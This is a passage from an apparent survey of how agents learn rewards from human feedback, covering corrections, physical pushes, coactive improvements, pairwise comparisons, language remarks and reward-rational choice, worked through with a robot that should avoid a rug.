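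Pérez-Dattari and colleagues also used a simulated teacher to examine how much harm bad corrections do. Agents with the memory learned better from corrections that were wrong 20% of the time than agents without it learned from perfect ones. A wrong "more" moves the action by one step, and the next correction can reverse it. But the simulated errors were random, and the errors of a person who consistently misjudges which way to steer would not cancel out.

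### Taking over the controls

DAgger has an optional version in which the teacher controls some of the steps, chosen at random with a probability that falls from round to round. Intervention methods instead let the teacher decide when to take over and when to hand back control. The agent adds the states and actions from her turn to its training data. Najar and Chetouani describe an early system by Chernova and Veloso (2009), in which a robot repeated what it had learned from demonstrations while the teacher corrected any wrong actions.

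This approach suits a physical robot much better than DAgger's basic form, where the agent has to finish making its mistakes before anyone labels them. The teacher also steers a machine that responds to her, so she doesn't have to guess the right action from a recording. She provides data only where the agent needs help.

However, she has to keep watching, and if she takes over when the robot already has one wheel on the rug, her actions show how to get off the rug but not how to avoid it. An agent that trains only on her actions might keep driving onto the rug and leaving again. It could learn to avoid the rug if it also learned from when she chose to step in, or from her not stepping in earlier, but that requires a theory of what people mean by intervening.

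### Advice inside reinforcement learning

If the task does have a reward function, the agent can learn from it wherever the teacher has nothing to say. Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, designed a simple method of this kind. They compare advice to a push on a child wearing roller skates, who keeps rolling for a while before friction stops her:

1. When the teacher says "right", the agent goes right at once, whatever it had been about to do.
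2. It keeps going right for a fixed number of steps $S$, then returns to ordinary reinforcement learning. Low friction means a large $S$.
3. It saves the advice for every state it passes through on the way, unless that state already has some, and follows it whenever it comes back.
4. If the teacher later says something different in one of those states, the new advice replaces the old.

The designer gets $S$ by multiplying the number of seconds that advice should last by the number of steps per second. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with 2 to 8 seconds. At two steps a second, advice that lasts four seconds covers eight steps.

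They tested it in a small game where the agent has to find an injured person and carry him out of a building with a radiation leak. With $S = 5$, two pieces of advice from a simulated teacher, "down" and "right", were enough for the agent to finish in 10 steps with a reward of 102, from the first attempt. This route passes next to the radiation. With four pieces of advice, the agent went around the radiation instead, finishing in 12 steps with a reward of 100.

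An ordinary reinforcement learning agent might follow the safer route for a while, but it would eventually find that the dangerous one scores two points more. Krening and Feigh expect teachers to find this frustrating, because the agent seems to disregard their advice. Krening and Feigh's agent keeps following the advice. The rug's owner would want this if the robot's built-in reward counted only steps and ignored her rug.

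However, the reward can't correct the teacher's mistakes, so bad advice stays until she notices and replaces it. In one simulation, advice that lasted five steps helped at first but later led to worse results than advice that lasted one step. The agent had carried some of the advice over to squares next to a wall and kept walking into the wall. The simulated teacher spoke at random, at only 20% of the steps, and took many attempts to correct this. Krening and Feigh believe a person would have stepped in quickly, which is one reason they then tested the method with people.

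### Learning an objective from a push

All these methods change what the agent does in particular states or similar ones. A correction can also be evidence about why the teacher wants something different. Robots that work close to people usually treat a push as a disturbance, giving way and then returning to their planned path. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that the push is information about how the robot should be doing the task. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues give the full method in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021).

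It assumes that the return of a path $\xi$ is a weighted sum of features, $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. For the robot with the cup, the features are the number of steps and the number of rug cells, and the weights are $-1$ and $-w$. The robot knows the features but not all of the weights. It plans the best path $\xi_r$ for its current estimate of the weights, $\hat\theta$, and then someone pushes the robot.

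The push affects only one moment, so the robot first has to work out what whole path the teacher has in mind. It computes

$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$$

$U_h$ contains the force of the push at the moment it happened and zeros everywhere else, and $\mu$ sets how much a push of a given strength bends the path. The matrix $A$ links each point on the path to its neighbours, so the push bends the whole path smoothly, like an elastic band with both ends pinned down, instead of moving one point sideways.

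The robot then compares the features of the two paths and moves its weights by the difference:

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big]$$

This rule follows from a model of the teacher, who is more likely to push towards a path the higher its return and the less effort the push takes. After some approximations, the best new estimate is the $\theta$ that maximises

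$$\theta \cdot \big[\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big] - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\lVert\theta - \hat\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term favours weights that make the bent path look better than the planned one, and the second keeps them close to the old estimate. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update. If the bent path "passes further away from an object", the weight on distance from that object increases (*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

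Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of $w = 0$ and a fixed reward of −1 per step, and heads straight across the rug. The teacher pushes it sideways onto the edge route, which reduces the number of rug cells from 3 to 1, a change of −2. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight on rug cells goes from 0 to −2, so the robot's estimate becomes $w = 2$. The three routes are then worth −10, −8 and −10, so the robot will take the edge route without another push.

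The push shows in which direction the weight should move, but how far it moves depends on $\alpha$, which the designer chooses. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimate is $w = 1$, so the straight route and the edge tie at −7, and she may have to push again. With $\alpha = 2.5$, the same push gives $w = 5$, and the robot takes the detour, which she did not ask for.

Unlike simply adopting the bent path, learning weights lets a robot apply a correction to new situations. A robot that has learned to avoid one rug will also avoid the next one. In Losey and colleagues' simulations, a robot that learned weights needed fewer pushes to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop than one that only bent its path.

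They also tested the method with ten people and a robot arm with seven joints. The arm carried a cup and made a different mistake in each of three tasks: tilting the cup, holding it too high above the table, or passing it over a laptop. Each person used two versions of the robot, one that learned from pushes and one that gave way and then resumed its old path. With the learning robot, people used significantly less force, spent less time pushing, and got a path closer to the desired one. On seven-point scales, they rated it 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for the other robot, but they didn't find it significantly more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

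These are large differences, but the comparison was with a robot that could not learn at all. All ten participants had technical backgrounds. The researchers chose the objective, showed people the desired path beforehand, and left only one weight unknown in each task. So the study is good evidence that robots can use pushes as information, but weaker evidence of how well the method would uncover a preference that someone hasn't spelled out.

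### Clumsy teachers

A push takes less work than a demonstration because the teacher only has to move the arm in roughly the right direction, rather than guide it through the whole task. The robot plans the rest. But people are clumsy with a seven-jointed arm. Someone who pulls the cup down towards the table may also tilt it by accident, and the update will treat the tilt as intentional.

Losey and colleagues therefore tried a version that updates only one weight per correction, for the feature that changed the most. In a simulation with a teacher who tended to pull the robot towards herself by accident, this version cut the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56. In a study with twelve people, the robot estimated the objective better by learning one feature at a time when both the tilt and the height were wrong at the start. When only the height was wrong, this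 version disturbed the tilt weight less but learned the height weight less well. It made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, but people spent no less time correcting the robot and used no less force.

Some pushes make sense only in combination, for instance when one arm has to move so that another can avoid a cupboard without squashing the bag between them. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to such cases by learning from the whole sequence of pushes.

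A harder problem is that the robot needs to have the right features already. If the teacher pushes it off the rug because the cat is asleep there, and the robot has no feature for cats, it will infer that she cares about the rug. Losey and colleagues' participants dealt with two or three easy-to-understand features, so the study leaves open how well the method works with many features or with ones that mean nothing to the person pushing.

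## The case for saying which behaviour is better

The case for improvement judgements is that people can often compare two behaviours even when they cannot score them consistently or produce the best one. The rug's owner may be unable to score a trip across her rug, and she may never have noticed that the robot could cut over the rug's edge. But if she sees it go straight across and later take the detour, she can still say which trip she preferred.

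Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, compare saying which behaviour is better to using a search engine. Few people could name the best web page for every query, but they can easily click on a better result than the top one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for the movements of simulated robots, but they were reporting their own experience and did not test this in a controlled study. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still describes researchers as assuming that comparisons are easier.

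### Coactive learning

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, turned the idea into a learning procedure. They had in mind search engines, film recommenders and translation programs, whose users improve the results as they use them. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D and the user clicks on B and D, it can infer that she would have preferred the order B, D, A, C, though another order may be better still.

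The procedure assumes that the value of a result $y$ in a situation $x$ is a weighted sum of features, $U(x,y) = w_* \cdot \phi(x,y)$, with weights $w_*$ that the system can't see. In each round $t$:

1. The system proposes the result $y_t$ that has the highest value under its current weights $w_t$.
2. The user returns a result $\bar y_t$ that is somewhat better, or the same one if she has no improvement to offer.
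3. The system adds the difference in features to its weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t, \bar y_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t)$$

This is the rule for learning from a push, with a step size of 1. Suppose the robot has the correct penalty of 1 for each step, starts with an estimate of $w = 0$ for the rug, and proposes going straight. The teacher hasn't thought of the edge, so she shows it the detour. The detour reduces the number of rug cells from 3 to 0, so the weight on rug cells goes from 0 to −3 and the robot's estimate becomes $w = 3$. It now takes the edge, which is better than the detour it would have taken by copying her.

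The numbers in this example make learning easier for the robot. If it also had to learn the penalty for each step, starting from a weight of −1, the same improvement would raise that weight by 6, to 5, and the robot would favour long walks. The teacher would have to return the edge three times before the robot chose it.

### How good an improvement has to be

Shivaswamy and Joachims measure an improvement by how much of the gap to the best result $y_t^*$ it closes. Feedback is strictly $\alpha$-informative if, in every round,

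$$U(x_t,\bar y_t) - U(x_t,y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big[U(x_t,y_t^*) - U(x_t,y_t)\big]$$

for some $\alpha$ above 0 and at most 1. Going straight is worth −13 to the teacher and the edge −9, so the gap is 4. The detour, at −10, closes 3 of it, and her feedback in that round is $\alpha$-informative for any $\alpha$ up to 0.75. This $\alpha$ describes the teacher, and the system doesn't need to know it, whereas the $\alpha$ in the rule for pushes was a step size that the designer chose.

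Real users sometimes improve too little or return something worse, so Shivaswamy and Joachims subtract a slack term $\xi_t \ge 0$ from the right-hand side, just large enough to make the inequality true. In a weaker version, the inequality only has to hold on average over the user's possible responses.

They judge the system by its regret, the average gap over $T$ rounds between the value of the best result and the value of the proposed one. They prove that

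$$\text{REG}_T \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \;+\; \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

- $R$ is the greatest possible length of a feature vector and $\lVert w_*\rVert$ is the length of the true weight vector. Together they set the scale on which values differ.
- $\sqrt{T}$ makes the second term shrink with practice. Four times as many rounds halve it.
- $\alpha$ makes both terms larger when the teacher's improvements are small. Going from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 0.1$ multiplies the second term by ten, and the system needs a hundred times as many rounds to make up for it.
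- The first term is the average slack divided by $\alpha$. If users keep making mistakes at the same rate, more rounds don't reduce it.

The proof starts from the fact that the system always proposes what its current weights rate highest. Each update therefore moves the weights towards a result that they rated no higher than the proposal. This limits the growth of the weight vector, whose length after $T$ rounds is at most $2R\sqrt{T}$. Each update also increases the product $w_{t+1} \cdot w_*$ by exactly the true improvement in that round, so the improvements can't add up to more than $2R\sqrt{T}\,\lVert w_*\rVert$. If each improvement closes at least a share $\alpha$ of the gap, the gaps can't add up to more than $1/\alpha$ times that amount. Dividing by $T$ gives the bound.

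Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no coactive algorithm can beat the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in the worst case, even if the user returns the best result every time. So if a teacher makes only small improvements, the agent's regret is larger by a constant factor but still falls at the same rate as with perfect answers. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the same update and worst-case rate from a more general scheme.

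In practice the constant factor may be small. When Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated users of a search engine with $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the regrets differed by much less than a factor of ten, because users who had to close only a tenth of the gap often closed more. They also checked whether real clicks amount to improvements, using records of 16 students who had answered ten questions with Google. Five human assessors judged that moving the clicked pages to the top improved the ranking for about 60% of queries and worsened it for about 10%. Most of the other rankings stayed the same because the student had clicked only on the top result or on nothing. The clicks were still accurate for students who had unknowingly received Google's results in reverse order.

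### Re-ranking and nudging a robot's paths

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, applied coactive learning to robot arms, and the 2016 paper describes the full system. The robot samples many possible paths and ranks them by its current weights. Its features include how close the carried object comes to things that are fragile, sharp or electronic, how far it tilts, and how contorted the arm is. A person can improve on the top path in three ways:

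- She watches the best-ranked paths on a tablet and clicks on the first one that beats the top one.
- She takes hold of the robot's wrist, which makes the arm feel weightless, and moves one point of the path.
- If the robot's hardware doesn't allow that, she drags the point on a screen.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on household and grocery checkout tasks, for which experts had rated thousands of paths from 1 to 5. The table gives the rating of each method's top choice as a share of the best rating available, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback:

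| Method | Grocery checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that only avoids collisions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Planner with hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learner that treats each returned path as the best one | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Coactive learner | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The third row shows what can happen when a learner mistakes an improvement for a demonstration. The teacher's first suggestion is only a little better than a bad path, and a learner that treats it as ideal collects examples that contradict her later suggestions. The two learners also update their weights differently, so the misreading may not explain the whole difference.

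Five students then trained a checkout robot themselves. They needed about three clicks and two adjustments of the arm per task, and 5.5 minutes on average. After about five pieces of feedback, they rated its paths above those of a program trained on the experts' ratings. The group was tiny and the students judged the result by their own standards, but those are the relevant standards for a robot that has to suit its user.

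### Picking the better of two clips

A coactive teacher has to find or make the improvement herself. Christiano and colleagues asked less of her. The agent produces both behaviours, and she picks one. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the reward predicted by a reward model $\hat r$.
2. The system cuts two clips of one to two seconds from its behaviour and shows them to the teacher. She says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them.
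3. The system trains the reward model to predict all her answers so far.

The link between rewards and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If $\hat R(\sigma)$ is the sum of predicted rewards over a clip $\sigma$, the probability that she prefers the first clip is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}$$

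Only the difference between the two sums matters, as with the Elo ratings of two chess players. The edge is worth 1 more than the detour, so the teacher should prefer it about 73% of the time. The detour is worth 3 more than going straight, so she should prefer it about 95% of the time. The formula assumes that she compares the rewards collected in the clips, and later researchers have disputed this.

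Training adjusts the reward model to make her actual answers as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \Big[\mu_1 \log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Big]$$

Here $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if she chose the first clip, the reverse if she chose the second, and both are 0.5 for a tie. Suppose she prefers the detour to going straight. A model with $w = 0$ gives that answer a probability of 0.0025, so its loss is 6.0. With $w = 3$ the loss is 0.05. If this were the only comparison, the loss would keep falling as $w$ grew, because her answer would become more probable. If she also prefers the edge to the detour, which a large $w$ makes unlikely, the total loss is lowest at about $w = 2.8$, close to the true value of 3.

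Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that she answers at random, because people slip even when the choice is obvious.

In their best-known demonstration, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright each time, using 900 comparisons they made themselves in less than an hour. They did not have to write a formula for a backflip or work out how to perform one on a single leg. A two-legged runner learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons.

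They also tried tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. On simulated robots, 700 human comparisons gave results close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed after 5,500 comparisons each, and in Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. When a simulated teacher gave exact scores for the clips instead of comparisons, the robots learned much worse, probably because the scores varied so widely. In Atari neither signal was consistently better. Developers later applied the same method to pairs of chatbot answers.

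### One bit per answer

The standard complaint about comparisons is that they carry little information. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) states that each answer gives at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely, so the 900 comparisons for the backflip contained at most 900 bits. Many answers contain less than one bit. For example, if the teacher always answers correctly, the robot can infer from her preference for the detour over going straight that $w$ is above 2. Asking her next to compare the edge with the straight route would add no information, because she prefers the edge whenever $w$ is above 1. Asking her to compare the edge with the detour would settle whether $w$ is below 4.

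So the agent should choose its questions well. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) selects them by information gain, which favours pairs where the agent can't predict the answer but expects the teacher to find it easy. An earlier method, volume removal, aimed to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible, but it produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart. Participants answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. In both tasks where they judged the outcome, they significantly preferred the behaviour learned through information gain. In simulations for *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), artificial teachers gave fewer wrong answers if they could say "about equal". The agent can learn from that answer too. Using it improved learning in three of the four tasks simulated in *Learning Preferences for Interactive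 Autonomy* (2022).

Counting bits per answer also leaves out how fast people answer. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, a teacher could make dozens of comparisons in the time it takes to guide a robot arm through one careful demonstration.

The teacher can also convey more in each answer by using words. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), people watch one trajectory and make a remark such as "move farther from the stove". A corrective COACH agent told "slower" changes its speed in that situation, whereas Yang and colleagues' robot uses "slower than that" as evidence about what the teacher values, which it can also apply to other trajectories.

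The robot first trains on pairs of trajectories with sentences describing how they differ. It learns to represent trajectories and remarks as vectors, so that adding the vector for "move farther from the stove" to the vector for the trajectory the user watched gives the vector for an imagined, improved trajectory. It then uses the Bradley-Terry model to draw two kinds of conclusion. The first is that the improved trajectory is better than the one she watched, which is all the robot would learn from an ordinary comparison. The second is that the improved trajectory is better than those other remarks would have produced, because she chose to mention the stove when she could have said "move faster". Most of the extra information comes from this second conclusion, which is reliable only if people mention what matters most to them.

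Ten people tried both remarks and comparisons on a real robot arm that had to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan. Remarks took 11.3% less time per question, including typing, because people had only one trajectory to watch. People also rated remarks 23.9% higher on average across the survey questions. Nine were satisfied with the speed of remarks and one with the speed of comparisons, but eight found comparisons convenient and six found remarks convenient. The robot could only handle remarks about objects from its training data.

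More recent systems use words to explain other signals. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) collects reasons along with preferences, because a reward model may otherwise learn to reward a cue that merely coincides with the better behaviour. For example, if the robot kept off the rug only in clips filmed in daylight, the model might learn to reward daylight. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) combine spoken remarks with physical corrections. A language model identifies which features a remark concerns, and the robot uses that information to interpret the push. If someone says "lower" while pulling down a cup, any tilt was presumably unintended. In simulated manipulation and driving, QuickLAP cut the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with using pushes alone or combining the two signals by simple rules.

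A misleading remark could do harm. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses comparisons and remarks to find the language model that best suits a user. In its analysis, informative remarks reduce the number of rounds needed, and each misleading remark adds at most a fixed amount to the bound on regret.

### Progress within a single attempt

Comparisons also need two behaviours that are worth comparing. Two summaries of the same text are easy to compare, but two five-minute sessions in which a person asked a robot for different things in different rooms are harder. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) solved this by having people compare moments within one session.

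They worked at the AI company DeepMind with agents in a simulated playhouse, where a person might say "Take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub". Raters watched recordings and clicked wherever the agent had made progress or gone backwards. Picking up the roll earned a positive mark and dropping it a negative one. A positive mark between two moments counts as a preference for the later one, and a negative mark as a preference for the earlier one. A network learns a utility $U(x_t)$ for everything that has happened up to time $t$, by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to such pairs of moments and skipping pairs with both kinds of mark in between. Abramson and colleagues call this inter-temporal Bradley-Terry modelling. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

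$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

Over a session, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. An agent that keeps picking up the roll and dropping it therefore gains nothing, as long as the utility falls back to its old value each time. If every positive mark earned a bonus instead, the agent could collect one each time it repeated the cycle.

Training on this reward improved agents that had already learned to imitate people. In live sessions, people judged 89% of the interactions successful, over nine-tenths of the rate for human players. The success rate roughly doubled on a test of putting one object next to another. The agents improved less at answering questions than at moving and handling things. They also needed about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 sessions, far more feedback than the rug's owner could give.

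The teacher now has to recognise progress. The first steps of the detour lead away from the table, and a rater might mark them as going backwards. Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could become short-sighted and avoid a step that raters often mark down, even when it is the only way to the goal.

Robotics researchers have taken up the idea of rewarding progress. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* and give the main reason for it, which is that a success signal at the end doesn't show whether the robot is advancing, standing still or undoing what it has done. *Robometer* (2026) trains a reward model on progress within trajectories and on comparisons between them. *Event2Reward* (2026) tests a reward model by whether it ranks a successful trajectory above an unsuccessful one. A model could pass that test and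 still not capture the rug owner's preference for the edge over the detour, since both get the cup to the table.

### When improvement stalls

When a beginner's attempts are all bad, knowing which of two is slightly better may not help much later. Jain and colleagues ran into this problem when the robot's top-ranked paths were all bad but already in the right order, so people had no better path to click on. They had people move the arm instead. Christiano and colleagues kept asking for new comparisons as the agent improved. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Abramson and colleagues likewise say that a reward model is useful only for behaviour close to what people have judged, so people have to keep judging as the agent changes.

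An agent can also keep returning to behaviours it has already tried. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues' robot changed its path after each remark and forgot the earlier ones. Its paths improved but never reached the best one, and it could get stuck alternating between several good ones. In the rug example, "stay off it" would send the robot on the detour, and "don't take so long" would send it straight across again. The remedy is to learn a reward from the whole history, because the remarks together imply that both the rug and the time matter.

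A stall that comes from the teacher is harder to fix. Suppose the robot takes the detour, and the teacher is content because she has never thought of the edge. She returns the same route in every round, so the improvement is 0 while the gap to the best route is 1. The slack $\xi_t$ must then be $\alpha \times 1$, and the first term of Shivaswamy and Joachims' bound is exactly 1. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the robot's regret, which is already 1, will be no more than about 1.

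*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), which analyses language models that learn from users' edits to the models' drafts, avoids this problem by assuming that the user has at least a small chance of turning any draft into the best possible answer. Someone who edits text for long enough might meet that condition, but a teacher who doesn't know that the robot can cut over the edge of the rug does not.

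## The case for treating every signal as evidence about one reward function

TAMER, DAgger and coactive learning each suit one kind of signal. An agent that applies the wrong rule can go wrong, like the learner in Jain and colleagues' tests that treated every improved path as the best one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single rule for all signals. They treat whatever the teacher does as a choice among options, and assume she is more likely to pick an option the better it serves her objective. The agent can then work out which reward functions would make her choice likely.

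### Options and what they stand for

The rule needs two ingredients. The choice set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the options the teacher picked from. The grounding $\psi$ maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. A press of a red button has no return of its own, but the robot's trip across the rug does. If $G_r(\xi)$ is the return of trajectory $\xi$ under reward function $r$, the probability that she picks option $c$ is

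$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, G_r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, G_r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The rationality coefficient $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always picks the best option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this choice model is the Bradley-Terry model.

| Signal | Choice set | Behaviour each option stands for |
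|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | +1 and −1 | +1: what the robot did; −1: what the teacher expected it to do |
| Correction by pushing | every push she could have given | the robot's path, bent smoothly by that push |
| Improvement | her improved trajectory and the robot's original | the trajectory itself |
| Comparison | the two trajectories shown | the trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | every trajectory she could have shown | the trajectory itself |

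Punishment has the least obvious grounding. Jeon and colleagues chose theirs because experiments suggest that people grade an agent against their expectations. "Bad" then means that the robot's path was worse than the one the teacher had in mind, which the robot may never have seen. They note that Jain and colleagues' update for improvements treats the improved path as a demonstration, though each update takes only a small step towards it. They suggest treating the improvement as a comparison with the robot's original path instead. When advice concerns a single step, the teacher chooses among actions, and the action value under the best possible policy replaces the return.

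The same method applies to behaviour not intended as teaching. If the teacher switches the robot off, she preferred it to stand still rather than carry on. If a carpet is still pristine when the robot arrives, the people who live in the house have probably chosen to walk around it.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from the idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only that the teacher's choices fall short of the best return by $\epsilon$ on average. Of the many probability distributions that fit this description, the formula above is the one that adds no further assumptions (technically, the one with the highest entropy), and $\epsilon$ determines $\beta$. With $w = 3$, a teacher with $\beta = 0.5$ recommends the edge 57% of the time, the detour 35% and the straight route 8%. On average she falls about 0.66 short of the best return, compared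 with 1.67 for a teacher who recommends routes at random.

### Several signals, one calculation

If the teacher's signals are independent of one another once we know the reward function, their probabilities multiply:

$$P(r \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \;\propto\; P(r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)$$

$P(r)$ is the agent's belief about the reward function before it receives any signal, and each signal has its own choice set, grounding and coefficient $\beta$. The choice sets and coefficients determine how many comparisons one demonstration is worth, so nobody has to decide that separately.

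Suppose the robot has just gone straight across the rug and, for now, that the teacher never errs. "Bad" means that she had a better route in mind, which puts $w$ above 1, because the edge beats the straight route when $-6 - w > -4 - 3w$. The detour beats the straight route only when $w$ is above 2, so a robot that knew she expected the detour could conclude more. "Take the edge" means that the edge beats both other routes, which puts $w$ between 1 and 4. "The detour is better than straight" puts $w$ above 2. The true value of $w$, 3, is in all three ranges.

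Suppose the robot misreads the last remark as "the detour is best". The detour would then have to beat the edge as well, so $-10 > -6 - w$ and $w$ must be above 4. The teacher's remark was true, but the robot has ruled out the true value of $w$ because it assumed the wrong choice set.

Noise makes these conclusions less certain. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the robot initially believes that $w$ is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5. The detour is worth 3 less than the straight route if $w = 1$, 3 more if $w = 3$ and 9 more if $w = 5$. The formula gives the remark "the detour is better" a probability of 0.18, 0.82 and 0.99 in these cases, respectively. Dividing each probability by their total, 1.99, gives the robot's new belief. The other rows of the table are calculated in the same way. The first row assumes that the teacher expected the edge.

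| Remark | Without noise | $w=1$ | $w=3$ | $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" (about the straight route) | $w > 1$ | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| "Take the edge" | $1 < w < 4$ | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| "The detour is better than straight" | $w > 2$ | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| The same, misread as "the detour is best" | $w > 4$ | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The grade and the comparison are both evidence for 5 over the true value, since a teacher who hates having the robot on her rug would be even more likely to make those remarks. The advice is evidence against 5, because a teacher with $w = 5$ would have recommended the detour. If the robot hears all three remarks and reads them correctly, it gives 3 a probability of 0.51 and 5 a probability of 0.44. With the misreading in place of the comparison, it gives 5 a probability of 0.53 and 3 a probability of 0.41.

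The error also grows with repetition. If the teacher makes the same remark after ten trips, the correct reading raises the odds of 5 against 3 to about 7 to 1, and the misreading raises them to about 310 to 1. Even the correct figure is doubtful, because ten repetitions of one opinion may not be ten independent pieces of evidence.

Jeon and colleagues work through a noise-free example with a robot arm that must trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. A designer's hand-written reward function produces the right paths in two training scenes, but many other reward functions produce the same paths there and bad ones in two new scenes. After one improvement and one comparison, every remaining reward function gives the right path in all four scenes. This shows that the signals can complement each other when the teacher answers exactly as the model assumes. The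 example does not test whether real answers would rule out the wrong reward functions as effectively.

### Which signal to ask for

An agent with a single model of all signals can use information gain to choose between types of signal, and not only between pairs of trajectories. The expected gain from a question is

$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid r)}{P(c)}\right]$$

$P(c)$ is the overall probability of answer $c$ given the agent's current beliefs. The average runs over the reward functions the agent considers possible and the answers each would lead to. The designer can subtract a penalty from this average for the teacher's time.

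Jeon and colleagues tested this idea in eight small grid worlds, four for learning and four for checking the result, where the reward depended on the colours of the cells. The agent could ask a simulated teacher ten questions, each requesting a demonstration or a comparison. It chose them by volume removal, aiming to rule out as many reward functions as possible. Demonstrations were better early on, when the agent knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Using both led to lower regret than demonstrations alone and needed fewer questions than comparisons alone.

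The result seemed to justify common practice, since other researchers had already adopted this order by hand in motion planning and Atari games, but the simulated teacher never made mistakes. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* that the order depends on $\beta$. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when the teacher was reliable and less informative when she was not, even when $\beta$ was the same for both.

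The rug shows why. Suppose the robot can either ask for the best route or ask whether the detour beats going straight:

| | "Which route is best?" | "Is the detour better than straight?" |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable teacher ($\beta = 0.5$) | 0.27 bits | 0.44 bits |
| Reliable teacher ($\beta = 5$) | 1.09 bits | 0.92 bits |

The unreliable teacher recommends the edge 45% of the time if $w = 1$, 57% if $w = 3$ and 37% if $w = 5$, so the robot will often hear "the edge" and learn little about $w$ from it. A comparison lets the robot leave out the edge and ask about two routes whose returns differ a lot. The reliable teacher makes good use of the third option, so the open question is more informative with her. A designer who always starts with demonstrations therefore assumes that the teacher is good at giving them.

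### What the choice of signal reveals

Multiplying the probabilities treats the type of each signal as given. That is reasonable if the agent asks for a comparison and gets one. When the teacher can choose between pressing the stop button and steering, her choice is itself informative. Jeon and colleagues call it a meta-choice and model it with the same formula, applied one level up:

$$P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta_0\, \bar G_r(\mathcal{C}_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_0\, \bar G_r(\mathcal{C}_j)}}$$

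$\bar G_r(\mathcal{C}_i)$ is the return she can expect if she uses signal type $i$, and $\beta_0$ measures how well she chooses between types.

In a simulation, a robot had to cross a grid with lava on it. In one layout, every available correction led through lava, so the teacher switched the robot off. A robot that considered only the stop signal learned that stopping was better than carrying on. A robot that also considered the corrections she could have made instead became more confident that lava was bad. In the other layout, the teacher corrected the robot's path, and the robot learned from her decision not to switch it off that reaching the goal mattered. Learning from the teacher's choice of signal reduced regret, and the reduction was larger when she was better at choosing between signals.

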